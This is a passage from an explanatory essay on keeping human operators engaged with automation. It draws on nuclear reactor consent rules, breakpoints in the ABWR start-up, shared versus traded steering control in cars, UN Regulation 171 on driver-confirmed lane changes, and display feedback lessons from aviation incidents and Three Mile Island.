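The consent rule affects automatic load following, in which a plant adjusts its output to the grid's needs without an operator acting on each change. If the grid dispatcher's computer controlled the turbine directly, it could change the reactor's power without the consent of anyone in the control room. On a plain reading, the rule forbids this. The dispatcher can ask for more power, but a licensed operator has to decide whether to provide it.

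The text of neither rule gives a reason for it, so we can't assume the rules are meant to keep operators attentive. The documented basis for reserving the controls is the licensing system. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the regulator to determine what qualifications operators need and to license them, and licensing would have little effect if companies could let unlicensed people run the reactor. The consent rule seems to extend the same authority to equipment outside the definition of controls. It ensures that a qualified person knows about a change in power and can refuse it.

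Giving consent involves the operator in a decision that affects the outcome, so the rules may encourage engagement as a side effect. But they limit who may act and do not require designers to leave any task manual. Protection systems already act automatically, and a plant could probably automate much more of its routine control and still comply.

A related rule, more clearly about skill, requires applicants for an operator's licence to show that, as trainees, they made at least five significant control manipulations that affected reactivity or power. The NRC reminded companies of this requirement in an information notice after some had misinterpreted the definition of controls. At that time, trainees had to make the manipulations at the plant itself, but they can now also use a simulator that reproduces the plant.

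By July 2026, the regulations also included Part 53, a separate framework the NRC proposed in 2024 with advanced reactors in mind. Part 53 still reserves the controls for licensed operators, but it adds a category of "generally licensed" operators. It differs from 50.54(j) mainly in its rule for other equipment that may affect reactivity. Section 50.54(j) requires an operator's knowledge and consent to operate this equipment, while Part 53, according to the eCFR, allows its use only while an operator is monitoring plant conditions.

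The new wording seems to allow more automatic load following, since an operator can monitor a change in output without approving it. But an operator who only monitors doesn't have to make a decision, and people monitor poorly when little happens. This may matter little for reactors designed to need no operator action, but a plant that depends on its operators could lose a small source of engagement.

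### Sharing the steering wheel

Nuclear plants mostly assign whole tasks to either people or machines. In a car, a driver and a machine can also steer together. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) use Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 distinction between shared and traded control. In shared control, a person and a machine do the same task at the same time. In traded control, they take turns, so the driver either steers or supervises.

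In haptic shared control, the driver and the car both apply force to the steering wheel, which stays directly linked to the front wheels. A lane-departure warning is not shared control, because the driver still does all the steering. A car can also combine shared and traded control. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control can share control of steering with the car while trading control of speed.

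Leaving out friction and the forces from the tyres, the turning force on the steering wheel is

T = H + M

where T is the total torque, H is the torque from the human and M is the torque from the machine. In a simple design, the machine acts like a spring:

M = k(θ* − θ)

Here θ is the current angle of the steering wheel, θ* is the machine's target angle, and k is the stiffness of the spring. The further the driver turns the wheel from the target angle, the harder the wheel pushes back.

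Suppose the machine has failed to detect a motorcyclist and pushes the wheel to the left with a torque of 2 newton metres. If the driver pushes to the right with 3 newton metres, the net torque is 1 newton metre to the right, and the car moves away from the motorcyclist. The designer therefore has to cap the machine's torque at a level that any driver can easily overpower. Even when the driver does not resist, the pressure on the wheel shows which way the machine is steering.

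In traded control, the machine steers alone until the driver's torque on the steering wheel exceeds a threshold, and then the driver steers alone.

Haptic shared control, unlike the US reactor rules, has a documented purpose of keeping people attentive. Abbink and co-workers have explained that it is meant to keep people in the loop so they can catch the automation's errors, not to improve steering performance. Researchers had published on the idea by 2005. In 2012 Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested it on curves in a driving simulator and found that drivers kept to their lane better than in manual driving while steering less. In 2011 De Winter and Dodou had judged the performance gains over manual driving to be meagre.

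Carmakers already sell a basic version of this, lane-keeping assistance that applies a guiding torque while the driver holds the wheel. Some Level 2 cars instead switch off their steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, marks cars down for this when it rates partial automation because, it says, this can discourage drivers from steering. The concern is plausible, since a driver who moves over slightly to give a cyclist more room and then has to turn the system back on may leave the steering to the car next time.

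### A comparison under silent failures

Few experiments have compared shared and traded control directly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. The participants wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a two-lane country road, repeatedly overtaking slower vehicles while there was oncoming traffic. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and the participants had no pedals, so they could only steer.

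Each participant made four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. On each of these drives, the car at some point steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. With traded control, the car gave up the steering completely when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and it began to take the steering back once the driver had stayed below that level for a second.

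Participants reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner with shared control. Their strongest push on the wheel was also gentler, and the shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was slightly longer. The researchers had expected driver and car to work against each other less with shared control, but they found no difference in opposing torque.

The gap in reaction times is weaker evidence about attention than it looks, because the researchers measured reactions differently in the two conditions. They recorded a reaction under shared control when the driver's torque began to oppose the car's, and under traded control when the driver took authority from the car. A driver holding the wheel firmly might resist a sudden swerve before noticing the motorcyclist. That resistance could still prevent a crash, but it would show the value of having hands on the wheel and little about attention.

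Time to collision does not have this problem, but the two modes differed on it by only about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03). The researchers compared the modes on eight measures, and this result would not be significant after a standard Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

The experiment also could not show whether shared control keeps drivers attentive for long. Each drive lasted less than two minutes and included a failure, and the researchers had warned participants that the automation might make dangerous mistakes. The traded version had no audible warnings or requests to take over, which may have put it at a disadvantage. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation. The study gives some evidence that shared control helps an alert driver correct a steering error, but a test of engagement would need much longer drives with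 far fewer failures.

### Comfort, authority and reliance

Shared control gives drivers less of the rest they want from automation, because they have to keep both hands on the wheel and contribute to the steering. They may turn the system off if it seems to offer little in return. De Winter and his co-authors disagree about whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. One argues that haptic shared control may remedy the known problems of automation, and another that traded control is the most promising way to make roads safer. They agree in the end that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

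Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, build on that conclusion to propose cars that would adjust their automation to the driver's state and the surroundings. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how to calculate a driving environment's complexity in a way that helps assess risk.

Complexity is also a difficult basis for choosing between the two approaches, because a quiet motorway is a simple environment but is also where drivers find it hardest to stay attentive. Traded control is better there only if the automation fails so rarely that the loss of attention does less harm than the steering errors the automation prevents. A carmaker would need good data on failures to know whether that is true.

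Another objection is that when the driver and the car both apply force to the wheel, it can be unclear who is in charge. Some participants in the Delft experiment felt that the car was taking control away when it pushed against them. One felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves, or when the car looked able to finish a manoeuvre without help. In drives with more opposing torque, participants agreed less strongly that the car understood their intentions. A designer can reduce the conflict by weakening the car's torque, but the car then gives less help when the driver makes a mistake.

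Drivers may still come to rely on the machine under shared control. If the driver stops pushing, H falls to zero and T equals M, so the machine steers by itself. A driver who learns that this usually works can rest both hands on the wheel and merely supervise. A system could require a minimum effort from the driver, but holding the wheel a little tighter to trigger a sensor would be busywork.

Designers also cannot rely on drivers to judge their own performance, because a driver can feel in control without being ready. George and colleagues expected participants who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but those who reacted more slowly reported more control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may give a stronger feeling of having acted.

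Sharing the steering also does not in itself involve the driver in braking. A driver who steers around every bend may still expect the car to stop for a queue of traffic, because it always has before. Designers could extend shared control to speed with a haptic accelerator pedal, which guides the driver by pushing back against the foot. Mulder and co-workers had described such a pedal by 2008. The driver would then help control both speed and direction, but the car would relieve the driver of even less of the work.

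## Automation that stops and waits for the operator's approval

A hold point, called a breakpoint in some designs, is a place in an automatic sequence where the machine stops until the operator approves the next stage. It leaves some decisions to people even when the machine does nearly all the work. For example, an automatic start-up might heat a reactor to its operating temperature and then wait for an operator to confirm that the plant is ready for more power.

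Hold points sacrifice less efficiency than manual control, because the machine still carries out the steps between them. They may also keep operators informed, since having to approve the next stage gives them a reason to find out how the last one went. But operators can approve a stage without checking anything. Hold points also make sense only where the machine can safely wait for an answer, which it can during much of a reactor's start-up but for only a few decisions on the road, such as when to change lanes.

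### Consent and veto

A machine under management by consent acts only after a person approves, while one under management by exception announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless someone stops it.

Whether automation needs approval or only allows a veto matters most when the operator does nothing. If the operator has fallen asleep, a start-up that continues unless someone vetoes it will carry on unsupervised. One that needs approval will stop at the next hold point, and a colleague will eventually ask why it has stopped.

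Automation that waits for the operator's approval is safer wherever waiting does little harm. If a reactor pauses halfway through a normal start-up, its owner usually loses only time and electricity. Emergency cooling cannot wait, so protection systems start it without anyone's approval.

A veto takes less of the operator's time than approval does, but it works only if the operator has enough notice to decide. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand a message and the machine acts after 10, the operator can't judge in time whether to veto.

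US regulations require a licensed operator's consent before other people use equipment that could affect reactivity. A hold point, where the automation stops and waits for the operator's approval, builds a similar requirement into a machine.

### Starting an advanced boiling water reactor

A boiling water reactor boils water in the reactor vessel and sends the steam to the turbine. Operators can change its power by moving the control rods or by changing how fast water flows through the core. Faster flow temporarily reduces the amount of steam in the core, leaving more liquid water to slow the neutrons. Slower neutrons split uranium more readily, so the power rises.

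The advanced boiling water reactor (ABWR) automates much of its start-up. GE-Hitachi's *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 2 Chapter 7 Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2019) describes the automation, and GE-Hitachi's *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 2 Chapter 18 Human Factors Engineering* (2019) explains how operators use it.

A computer program called the Power Generation Control Subsystem directs start-up, shutdown and normal changes in power. It sends commands and new target values to lower-level controllers. One regulates reactor power, and another runs the turbine, the feedwater supply and related equipment.

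Operators direct the program through a series of breakpoint controls on their console. Each stage goes as follows:

1. The computer checks that the plant meets all the prerequisites for the stage, then signals that the operator may start it.
2. The operator verifies that the plant is ready.
3. The operator starts the stage from the console.
4. The computer sends commands to the controllers, which carry out the stage.
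5. If the stage includes a step that the computer cannot perform, it prompts the operator and continues only after the operator has done the step by hand.

The power regulator starts working as the reactor approaches criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. The regulator determines when to withdraw, insert or stop the control rods, and a separate rod control system selects which rods to move, based on a prescribed sequence and the rods' current positions.

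As the reactor heats up, the regulator also adjusts the target for steam pressure. Another controller can hold the pressure steady by using valves to send steam past the turbine to the condenser while the turbine comes up to speed and connects to the grid. The regulator then raises the power by moving rods or changing the flow, but never both at once. It follows a preset path that avoids combinations of power and flow at which the reactor could become unstable.

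Operators still do some of the start-up themselves. For example, they turn the reactor mode switch, whose positions include "startup" and "run". Its position affects which neutron readings block the rods from moving. The computer also cannot directly change the status of any safety system, so it prompts an operator to do so. These steps involve operators more than giving approval does, because operators have to act on the plant and see the result.

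GE-Hitachi's description of the breakpoints does not specify what an operator has to verify. Before approving an increase in power, a careful operator might check the water level, pressure, rod positions and any active alarms, and ask whether each reading is what the last stage should have produced, but an operator in a hurry might check only that the computer permits the increase.

### When something goes wrong during a stage

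If any system or component behaves abnormally during a stage, the program switches to manual mode, stops the operation in progress and sounds alarms. It also switches to manual after a scram, a turbine trip or a failure of its own equipment. Operators must consent at each breakpoint, and they can also stop a stage at any time. When conditions permit, they can restart the automation by hand.

As Bainbridge warned, this returns control to people when the plant is behaving abnormally. In manual mode, they also get no guidance from the computer. The reactor's temperature and pressure may continue to change after the sequence stops.

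Still, these operators are much better off than a driver whose car suddenly stops steering. The logic in each plant system keeps responding automatically, and the independent protection system can still scram the reactor. Operators who checked the plant properly at the last breakpoint also know what state it was in when the stage began, so they have less to work out.

The ABWR also has automatic stops that are not hold points. If power in one part of the core rises too far while rods are moving out, a monitor blocks the rods to protect the fuel, and an operator has to reset it by hand. A hold point is more useful for keeping operators involved in routine work because it occurs at a planned stage even if everything is going well, whereas the block occurs only when something approaches a limit.

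### Why the ABWR has breakpoints

GE-Hitachi does not present the breakpoints as a way to keep operators attentive. It says the process computer, which includes the start-up program, is meant to "increase the efficiency of plant performance". Two of the control room's design bases are to "promote efficient and reliable operation through application of automated operation capabilities" and to let two reactor operators run the plant in all conditions, with support from supervisors and other staff.

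These are reasons for automating the start-up, not for making the computer wait for approval. US rules that reserve reactor controls for licensed operators may be part of the explanation, but GE-Hitachi does not give them as a reason in its account of the breakpoints. The design is therefore good evidence that a plant can combine automation with regular approval, but it gives little reason to think anyone chose this arrangement to hold operators' attention.

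GE-Hitachi also leaves it to the company applying to build and operate the plant to evaluate how the automation affects operators' reliability and whether the design is appropriate. The company also has to consider malfunctions of the start-up program.

If breakpoints help operators stay attentive, they do so mainly during a start-up, when operators need the least help because the plant is changing and they have plenty to do. Once the reactor reaches steady power, it may run for months with few stages to approve. Even load following can be automatic, with controllers adjusting the flow through the core. Breakpoints therefore do little for a crew watching a steady plant at night.

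### Procedures on a screen

Computer-based procedures raise the same issue on a smaller scale. The IEEE 1786 guide classifies them by how much the computer does. The computer may only display the steps, may also evaluate them using plant data, or may execute a series of steps between hold points.

| The computer | The operator |
|---|---|
| Displays the steps | Finds the readings, judges whether each step is complete, and acts |
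| Evaluates the steps | Considers the computer's assessment and acts |
| Executes the steps between hold points | Checks the plant and approves the next series |

The ABWR has similar modes for running the whole plant. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks the plant's progress and shows operators the next step, but they have to activate every control themselves. In automatic mode, the computer carries out the steps. In manual mode, operators decide and act without the computer's help.

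Semi-automatic operation gives operators more to do than approving stages does, along with some practice using the controls. But operators who only follow each instruction are doing what the IAEA experts called "hard manual" work. They may also lose track of the wider plant when a computer finds the relevant readings for them, as Qing's students did. Performing 40 prompted steps therefore may not keep an operator better informed than stopping for four thorough checks.

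France's N4 reactors, which first produced power in the 1990s, have computerised control rooms where operators follow procedures on screen. A modernisation project at Ringhals 2 in Sweden introduced a computer system for the turbine. According to Modern Power Systems, the system issues commands in the correct order and monitors the plant to make sure they take effect. A graphical display helps operators understand how the plant changes as the sequence runs.

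One argument for the system at Ringhals was that it would help operators understand the sequence. A hold point informs them only at intervals, while a display can do so continuously. But operators can ignore a display while the sequence continues, whereas a hold point requires someone to respond.

### Considered and reflexive approval

That response may be just a habit. In the ABWR, the computer checks the prerequisites before an operator can start a stage, so the operator is nearly always verifying something that is already true. Suppose the computer wrongly gives permission once in 500 stages. An operator who never checks would be right the other 499 times and would see no sign in those stages that the habit is dangerous.

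Let q be the chance that the operator really checks at a hold point, and c the chance that a real check reveals a fault. The chance that a hold point catches the fault is then

d = q × c

If operators really check half the time and a real check reveals 80 percent of faults, they would catch 40 percent of faults (0.5 × 0.8), and the other 60 percent would get past the hold point. Better displays can increase the share of faults that a real check reveals, but they will not help much if operators seldom really check.

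Time pressure could lower q further. A sequence that waits for consent delays the whole start-up, and everyone in the control room can see who is causing the delay. An operator who spends ten minutes checking and finds nothing may feel the time was wasted.

Designers can make reflexive approval harder in several ways, but each has weaknesses. Requiring two separate actions prevents accidental presses. The ABWR, for example, requires two actions to manually start certain emergency rod insertions. But people who frequently use such a control can learn to perform both actions as one movement, so it is better at preventing slips than at making them think.

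A system could instead require the operator to enter a reading before continuing. This at least makes the operator look at the instrument. But as Bainbridge observed about logs, people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

Asking the operator for evidence that the computer did not use is more promising. In the ABWR, a large panel in front of the operators continuously shows measurements such as the reactor's water level, pressure and neutron level. Its fixed displays do not depend on the plant computer, so a careful operator may notice when the computer is wrong. But if the computer and the panel rely on the same faulty sensor, both will be wrong, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

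Designers can also use fewer hold points and put them before steps that are hard to reverse. Operators are more likely to take a request seriously if it is rare and the decision clearly matters. But a fault can then go unnoticed for longer between checks.

Instructors can use a simulator to test directly whether crews check the plant before approving a stage. They would have the computer permit a stage when the plant does not meet one of its prerequisites, and count how many crews start it anyway. Timing the approvals would be less informative, because although a crew that approves within a second has probably not checked, one that takes a minute may have been talking about something else.

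A request for approval could make a drowsy operator more alert even if the operator approves it without thinking, because it is an interruption, like Mackworth's telephone message. But pressing a button takes about a second and a stage may last an hour, so these interruptions would be much shorter and rarer than the ones that reduced the vigilance decrement in the later experiment.

### How long a fault can wait

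The time between hold points limits which problems they can catch. The following example is illustrative and does not describe a particular plant.

An automatic sequence takes six hours and has five evenly spaced hold points. Operators check the plant at each one and again at the end, so they check it once an hour. A fault that occurs at a random moment waits 30 minutes on average for the next check, and at most an hour. In general, if a sequence takes time T and has n evenly spaced hold points, then

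average wait = T / [2(n + 1)]

Six more hold points would allow a check every half hour and cut the average wait to 15 minutes. Each further reduction requires many more interruptions, and operators who face more requests may check each one less carefully.

The formula assumes that every check succeeds. If each check instead has a 0.4 probability of catching a fault, independently of the others, about 24 percent of faults will remain undetected at the end of the six hours. Late faults are the most likely to be missed because fewer checks remain. Alarms would catch many faults sooner, so hold points matter most for gradual problems and for faults that the alarm system misses.

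Waiting half an hour may be acceptable for a slow leak, but many road hazards leave a driver only seconds to respond. If the driver has two seconds, hold points would have to come at least every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour, and someone who looks at the road and makes a decision that often is in effect driving. Even then, if a hazard appeared just after one check, the driver would have no time left to respond at the next.

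Nuclear designers face the same limit and do not require the operator's approval for such fast events. If at least two of the ABWR's ten circulation pumps trip while the flow is low and power is at 30 percent or more, the automation inserts a preselected group of control rods. GE-Hitachi allows at most two seconds between the pump trip and the first movement of the rods. Operators can also start the insertion themselves, but the automation does not wait for them.

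### Lane changes that need the driver's approval

Waiting for the driver's approval suits planned manoeuvres better, because a car that has not yet changed lanes can usually stay where it is. The main international rules on this are in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171*, which took effect in September 2024. It sets conditions for approving cars with Level 2 automation, which it calls driver control assistance systems.

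In this regulation, a manoeuvre is a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or original direction of travel. The regulation's original version distinguishes three types by what the driver has to do.

| Type of manoeuvre | What it needs from the driver | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | A command that the car did not ask for | The car stays in its lane |
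| Driver-confirmed | Approval of the car's proposal | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | No objection after sufficient notice | The car goes ahead |

A driver-confirmed manoeuvre uses management by consent, and a system-initiated one uses management by exception. The car must not start any manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning the driver to pay attention. It may still miss a driver who is daydreaming because, as UNECE acknowledges, monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

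A driver-confirmed lane change resembles an ABWR breakpoint. The car proposes the change with a visual signal and must give the driver enough time to answer. It must have a justifiable reason for the change, and it may not propose one that would cross forbidden lane markings or if it has information that the change would make other road users brake or swerve unreasonably.

Traffic can change in the seconds between the car's proposal to change lanes and the driver's approval. After the driver confirms, the car therefore has to check again that its path is clear, that the reason for changing lanes still applies and that it can stay under stable control in the new lane.

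The regulation also sets a higher standard for lane changes that the car proposes and the driver confirms. In any lane change, the car should avoid making an approaching vehicle decelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared. In a driver-confirmed change, it should aim not to make that vehicle slow down at all unless the traffic requires it. If the car detects nothing behind it, it has to allow for a vehicle just beyond its sensors' range. For driver-confirmed changes, it has to assume a higher speed for that vehicle, such as 110 km/h instead of 100 on a road with a 100 km/h limit.

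These extra margins reduce the harm from reflexive approval, because the driver's glance in the mirror is not the only safeguard. But they may also make reflexive approval more common. If the car proposes only safe lane changes, drivers will learn that they can confirm without looking, just as operators can learn to approve stages without checking them because the computer already has.

UNECE does try to discourage this. Cars must tell drivers when to do something specific, such as check the mirrors, and carmakers must design the messages about driver-confirmed manoeuvres to avoid over-reliance. The regulation also requires the system as a whole to keep the driver engaged. Unlike the ABWR's breakpoints, these requirements therefore have attention as a documented purpose, but that does not show that asking drivers to confirm manoeuvres keeps them attentive.

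After confirming a lane change, the driver still has a short time to veto it, because the car normally has to signal for at least three seconds before it starts to cross the lane marking. The driver can also override the steering at any time with a force of no more than 50 newtons.

One approval can also cover several movements, because the regulation treats a connected series, such as changing lanes and then turning at a junction, as a single manoeuvre if it serves one goal. The driver gets fewer requests but has to approve the later movements before seeing the traffic that will affect them. The car's own checks and the driver's ability to override matter more as the series gets longer.

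Lane changes also share the main weakness of the ABWR's breakpoints. On an empty motorway, the car has no slow vehicles to overtake, so it may propose nothing for an hour. Drivers will get the most requests in busy traffic, which already gives them something to watch, and the fewest on monotonous roads, where attention fades. Carmakers can't add unnecessary lane changes to keep drivers involved, because the regulation forbids proposals without a justifiable reason.

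The regulation also allows carmakers to let drivers confirm or reject a change in the car's maximum speed before it takes effect. If automatic emergency braking has stopped the car, the regulation bars the system from resuming control of its speed until the driver acts. This stop is close to a true hold point because the car is stationary, waiting is usually safe, and the driver has a clear reason to look around.

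The regulation does not require the driver's approval when waiting for it would be dangerous. If a driver does not respond to repeated warnings, the car must stop itself safely. On a highway, a car that can propose or initiate lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane as it stops, where that is possible and safe.

### From consent to notice

Successive amendments have allowed cars to do more without the driver's approval. The 2024 text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left most of the rules for them to be added later. It did say that the car should, where possible, tell the driver at least three seconds ahead. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 108 metres in that time. Three seconds may be enough for drivers who are already watching the traffic, but it is very little for those who must first check what is around the car.

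The next version, the 01 series of amendments, added provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for omitting some requests to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The amendments took effect on 26 September 2025, according to the Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025).

A separate supplement removed the regulation's references to system-initiated manoeuvres to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 41 of the 61 parties applying the regulation were present for the vote and that all of them voted in favour. According to its summary, nobody had yet proposed approving such manoeuvres, which is hard to reconcile with the 01 series. The removal probably concerned only the original version, which is how GlobalAutoRegs describes the proposal elsewhere.

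The 02 series also covers system-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than highways and when the car does not ask the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). It strengthens the rules on driver monitoring and on reporting serious incidents. A UN committee adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative pointed to the frequent amendments and asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. This explains the frequent amendments but does not answer the question about safety. The chair of the meeting said the group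 would welcome safety data from all delegations.

The task force had some research to draw on. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists a July 2025 presentation by the European Commission and its Joint Research Centre on how controllable vehicles are and how readily drivers react. Both matter for a veto, which works only if drivers notice the manoeuvre in time and can then stop it.

Norway's representative also worried that the 02 series, with its hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, would make these cars too similar to automated vehicles that do not need supervision, though he or she welcomed the stronger driver monitoring. The concern is reasonable. A driver who has to confirm each lane change makes at least some decisions, while one who is only notified can go a whole journey without making any, even though the car still depends on that driver to notice its mistakes.

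The original regulation bars a car from starting a lane change when it detects that the driver is disengaged, but a driver may also look away when the car is halfway across the lane marking. In 2026 delegates received a proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, to require carmakers to describe what their systems would do in that case.

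## Showing people what the automation is doing

Manual tasks and hold points keep operators informed by giving them something to do. A good display might keep them just as well informed while the machine does all the work. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that people step in late or badly because automation gives them too little feedback, not because too much is automated.

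If Norman is right, designers can automate as much as they like, provided the displays are good enough. But if people learn the state of a plant mainly by running it, no display can fully replace running it. Accidents clearly show that misleading displays can do harm, but there is much less evidence that better displays keep people ready to step in.

### Norman's argument for feedback

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged. Like the controller in Bainbridge's example of a leaking tank, the autopilot had kept steady what people were watching, so only the size of its corrections showed the fault.

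Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. For the captain, this is also a kind of automation, since someone else does the flying. But unlike an autopilot, which makes the same corrections without reporting them, the first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more, and the captain would have looked into it.

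Norman also describes a crash on Cape Cod in 1979 that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered his calls anyway. In an earlier United Airlines study, captains in a simulator feigned subtle incapacitation while flying an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman takes this as evidence that missing feedback is the cause, whether a person or the automation is flying. But it also weakens his thought experiment, because human colleagues do not always speak up.

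In another of his cases, from 1987, a flight engineer was feeding all three engines of an airliner from one fuel tank when he noticed the level falling in a different tank. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot was compensating for the uneven weight.

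Norman emphasises the engineer's remark, but the case supports leaving work to people at least as strongly. The engineer was managing the fuel, so he had a reason to look at the gauges. The wheel had been turning slowly in front of both pilots, who were not flying by hand, and neither noticed until the engineer spoke. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the incident report.

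The crew had the information, but nothing drew their attention to it. More alarms would not necessarily have helped. Norman criticised alarms that each sound at a single threshold, because they multiply and are often unreliable. He wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the talk of an experienced crew. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report that it was correcting more than usual, but reporting every unforeseen problem would require automation that could reason about the whole aircraft. In 1989 he admitted that nobody knew how to build this, and that existing attempts irritated people as much as they informed them.

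### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor's coolant could no longer shed enough heat, so its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, to let some coolant out, and the reactor went into emergency shutdown. The pressure then fell, but the valve stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

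When the valve's indicator light in the control room went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But according to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the unlit light meant only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve.

This mistake affected how the operators interpreted their other readings. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which they expected because the valve had been leaking before the accident. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the coolant's pressure, so they thought the cooling system had plenty of water. In fact, the system was losing water through the valve at the top of that tank, and steam was forming elsewhere.

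Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost coolant. Within about five minutes, the operators sharply reduced the flow because they feared overfilling the system. Coolant escaped through the relief valve for more than two hours before the crew closed another valve in the same line. By then the core was overheating, and much of it melted.

These operators were present and engaged but not ready, because they misunderstood the state of the plant. They overrode the emergency cooling, which was responding correctly. Leaving more decisions to people can therefore make an accident worse if their displays mislead them.

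A panel that showed both the command and the valve's measured position would have revealed the conflict between them. A position sensor can also fail, so operators need independent evidence, such as the temperature of the pipe beyond the valve.

The light was itself meant to improve feedback. According to the President's Commission, it was installed because the valve had stuck open at the same plant a year earlier. The light appeared to show directly whether the valve was closed, so operators had less reason to work it out from other readings.

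Better feedback alone might not have been enough. The Commission also found that the operators had never had specific training on the dangers of saturation, when coolant is hot enough to boil at its current pressure. They could see that the pressure was low but did not recognise what it meant. Too much information was also a problem. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) mention the disorienting alarms and a printer that produced status updates one line at a time, too slowly for the operators to use.

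### What US reviewers look for

NRC staff also review the displays that operators use to supervise automation. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives principles for these reviews, developed from research and operating experience. It recommends that displays show the automation's goals, status, progress, reasoning and difficulties, and who is responsible for what. The table gives illustrative examples of some of these recommendations for a controller that keeps the water in a steam generator at the right level, and for a car with partial driving automation.

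| What to show | Water-level controller | Partially automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The target level | The set speed and the lane to follow |
| Mode | Automatic or manual | Steering and speed control, or speed control only |
| Progress | How far the level has moved towards a new target | How far a lane change has got |
| Limits | The valve is almost fully open | The lane markings are fading |
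| Failure | The controller has lost its level reading | Dirt is blocking the camera |

One of the review guidelines uses a leaking tank to explain why a display should show both the automation and the equipment it controls. If the tank has a constant cross-section A and its water level is h, then

A × (rate of change of h) = inflow − outflow − leak

While the controller holds the level steady, the left side is zero, so the inflow equals the outflow plus the leak. The leak therefore has no effect on the level until the inflow reaches its maximum.

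Suppose the plant draws 10 litres a second from the tank, the pump can supply 15, and a leak grows by 1 litre a second every hour. An operator who sees only the level will notice nothing for five hours, but one who sees the flows can find an unexplained difference of 1 litre a second after the first hour. When the level starts to fall, the flows also help the operator tell whether the pump has failed or the tank is leaking.

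A flow meter that reads too high would create the same difference without a leak. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) describes the research behind the NRC's guidance on detecting failures of this kind. The NRC added that guidance to the 2020 edition of its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700).

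NUREG-0700 also covers modes, which are different ways the same system can behave. Reviewers consider whether a display identifies the current mode, alerts operators when it changes, and makes clear what the change implies. In a boiling water reactor, for example, the mode switch determines which neutron monitors can scram the reactor. Monitors for intermediate power levels can do this in "startup" mode, but "run" mode bypasses them and relies on monitors for higher power. An operator who mistakes the mode will therefore misjudge which protections are active.

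The guidelines recommend that operators using on-screen procedures be able to check the computer's assessment of the plant, including its data and logic, and override it. A tick beside a completed step gives the operator little to check, but if the computer also shows the measured pressure, the required pressure and the sensor it used, the operator can compare them with other instruments.

Unlike most of the plant features described so far, these displays are documented as a way to keep operators aware. O'Hara and colleagues want them to help operators understand the automation, trust it only as much as it deserves, and take over if it fails. But the criteria in NUREG-0700 are not legal requirements, and reviewers can accept a design that departs from them.

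The evidence behind the principles is also limited. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that in many of the studies they used, students did fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. They found less research on displays for automation than on trust or levels of automation, and what they found dealt with very general features. That research supports showing operators the automation's goal, but gives little guidance on how to arrange a particular screen.

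### Testing transparency

Automation transparency is how much an interface shows about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The word can also mean almost the opposite. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing-into" transparency, which shows how the automation works, from "seeing-through" transparency, which makes the technology so unobtrusive that people seem to act directly on the task. The report came out of discussions between Idaho National Laboratory and the Norwegian institute that ran the Halden project.

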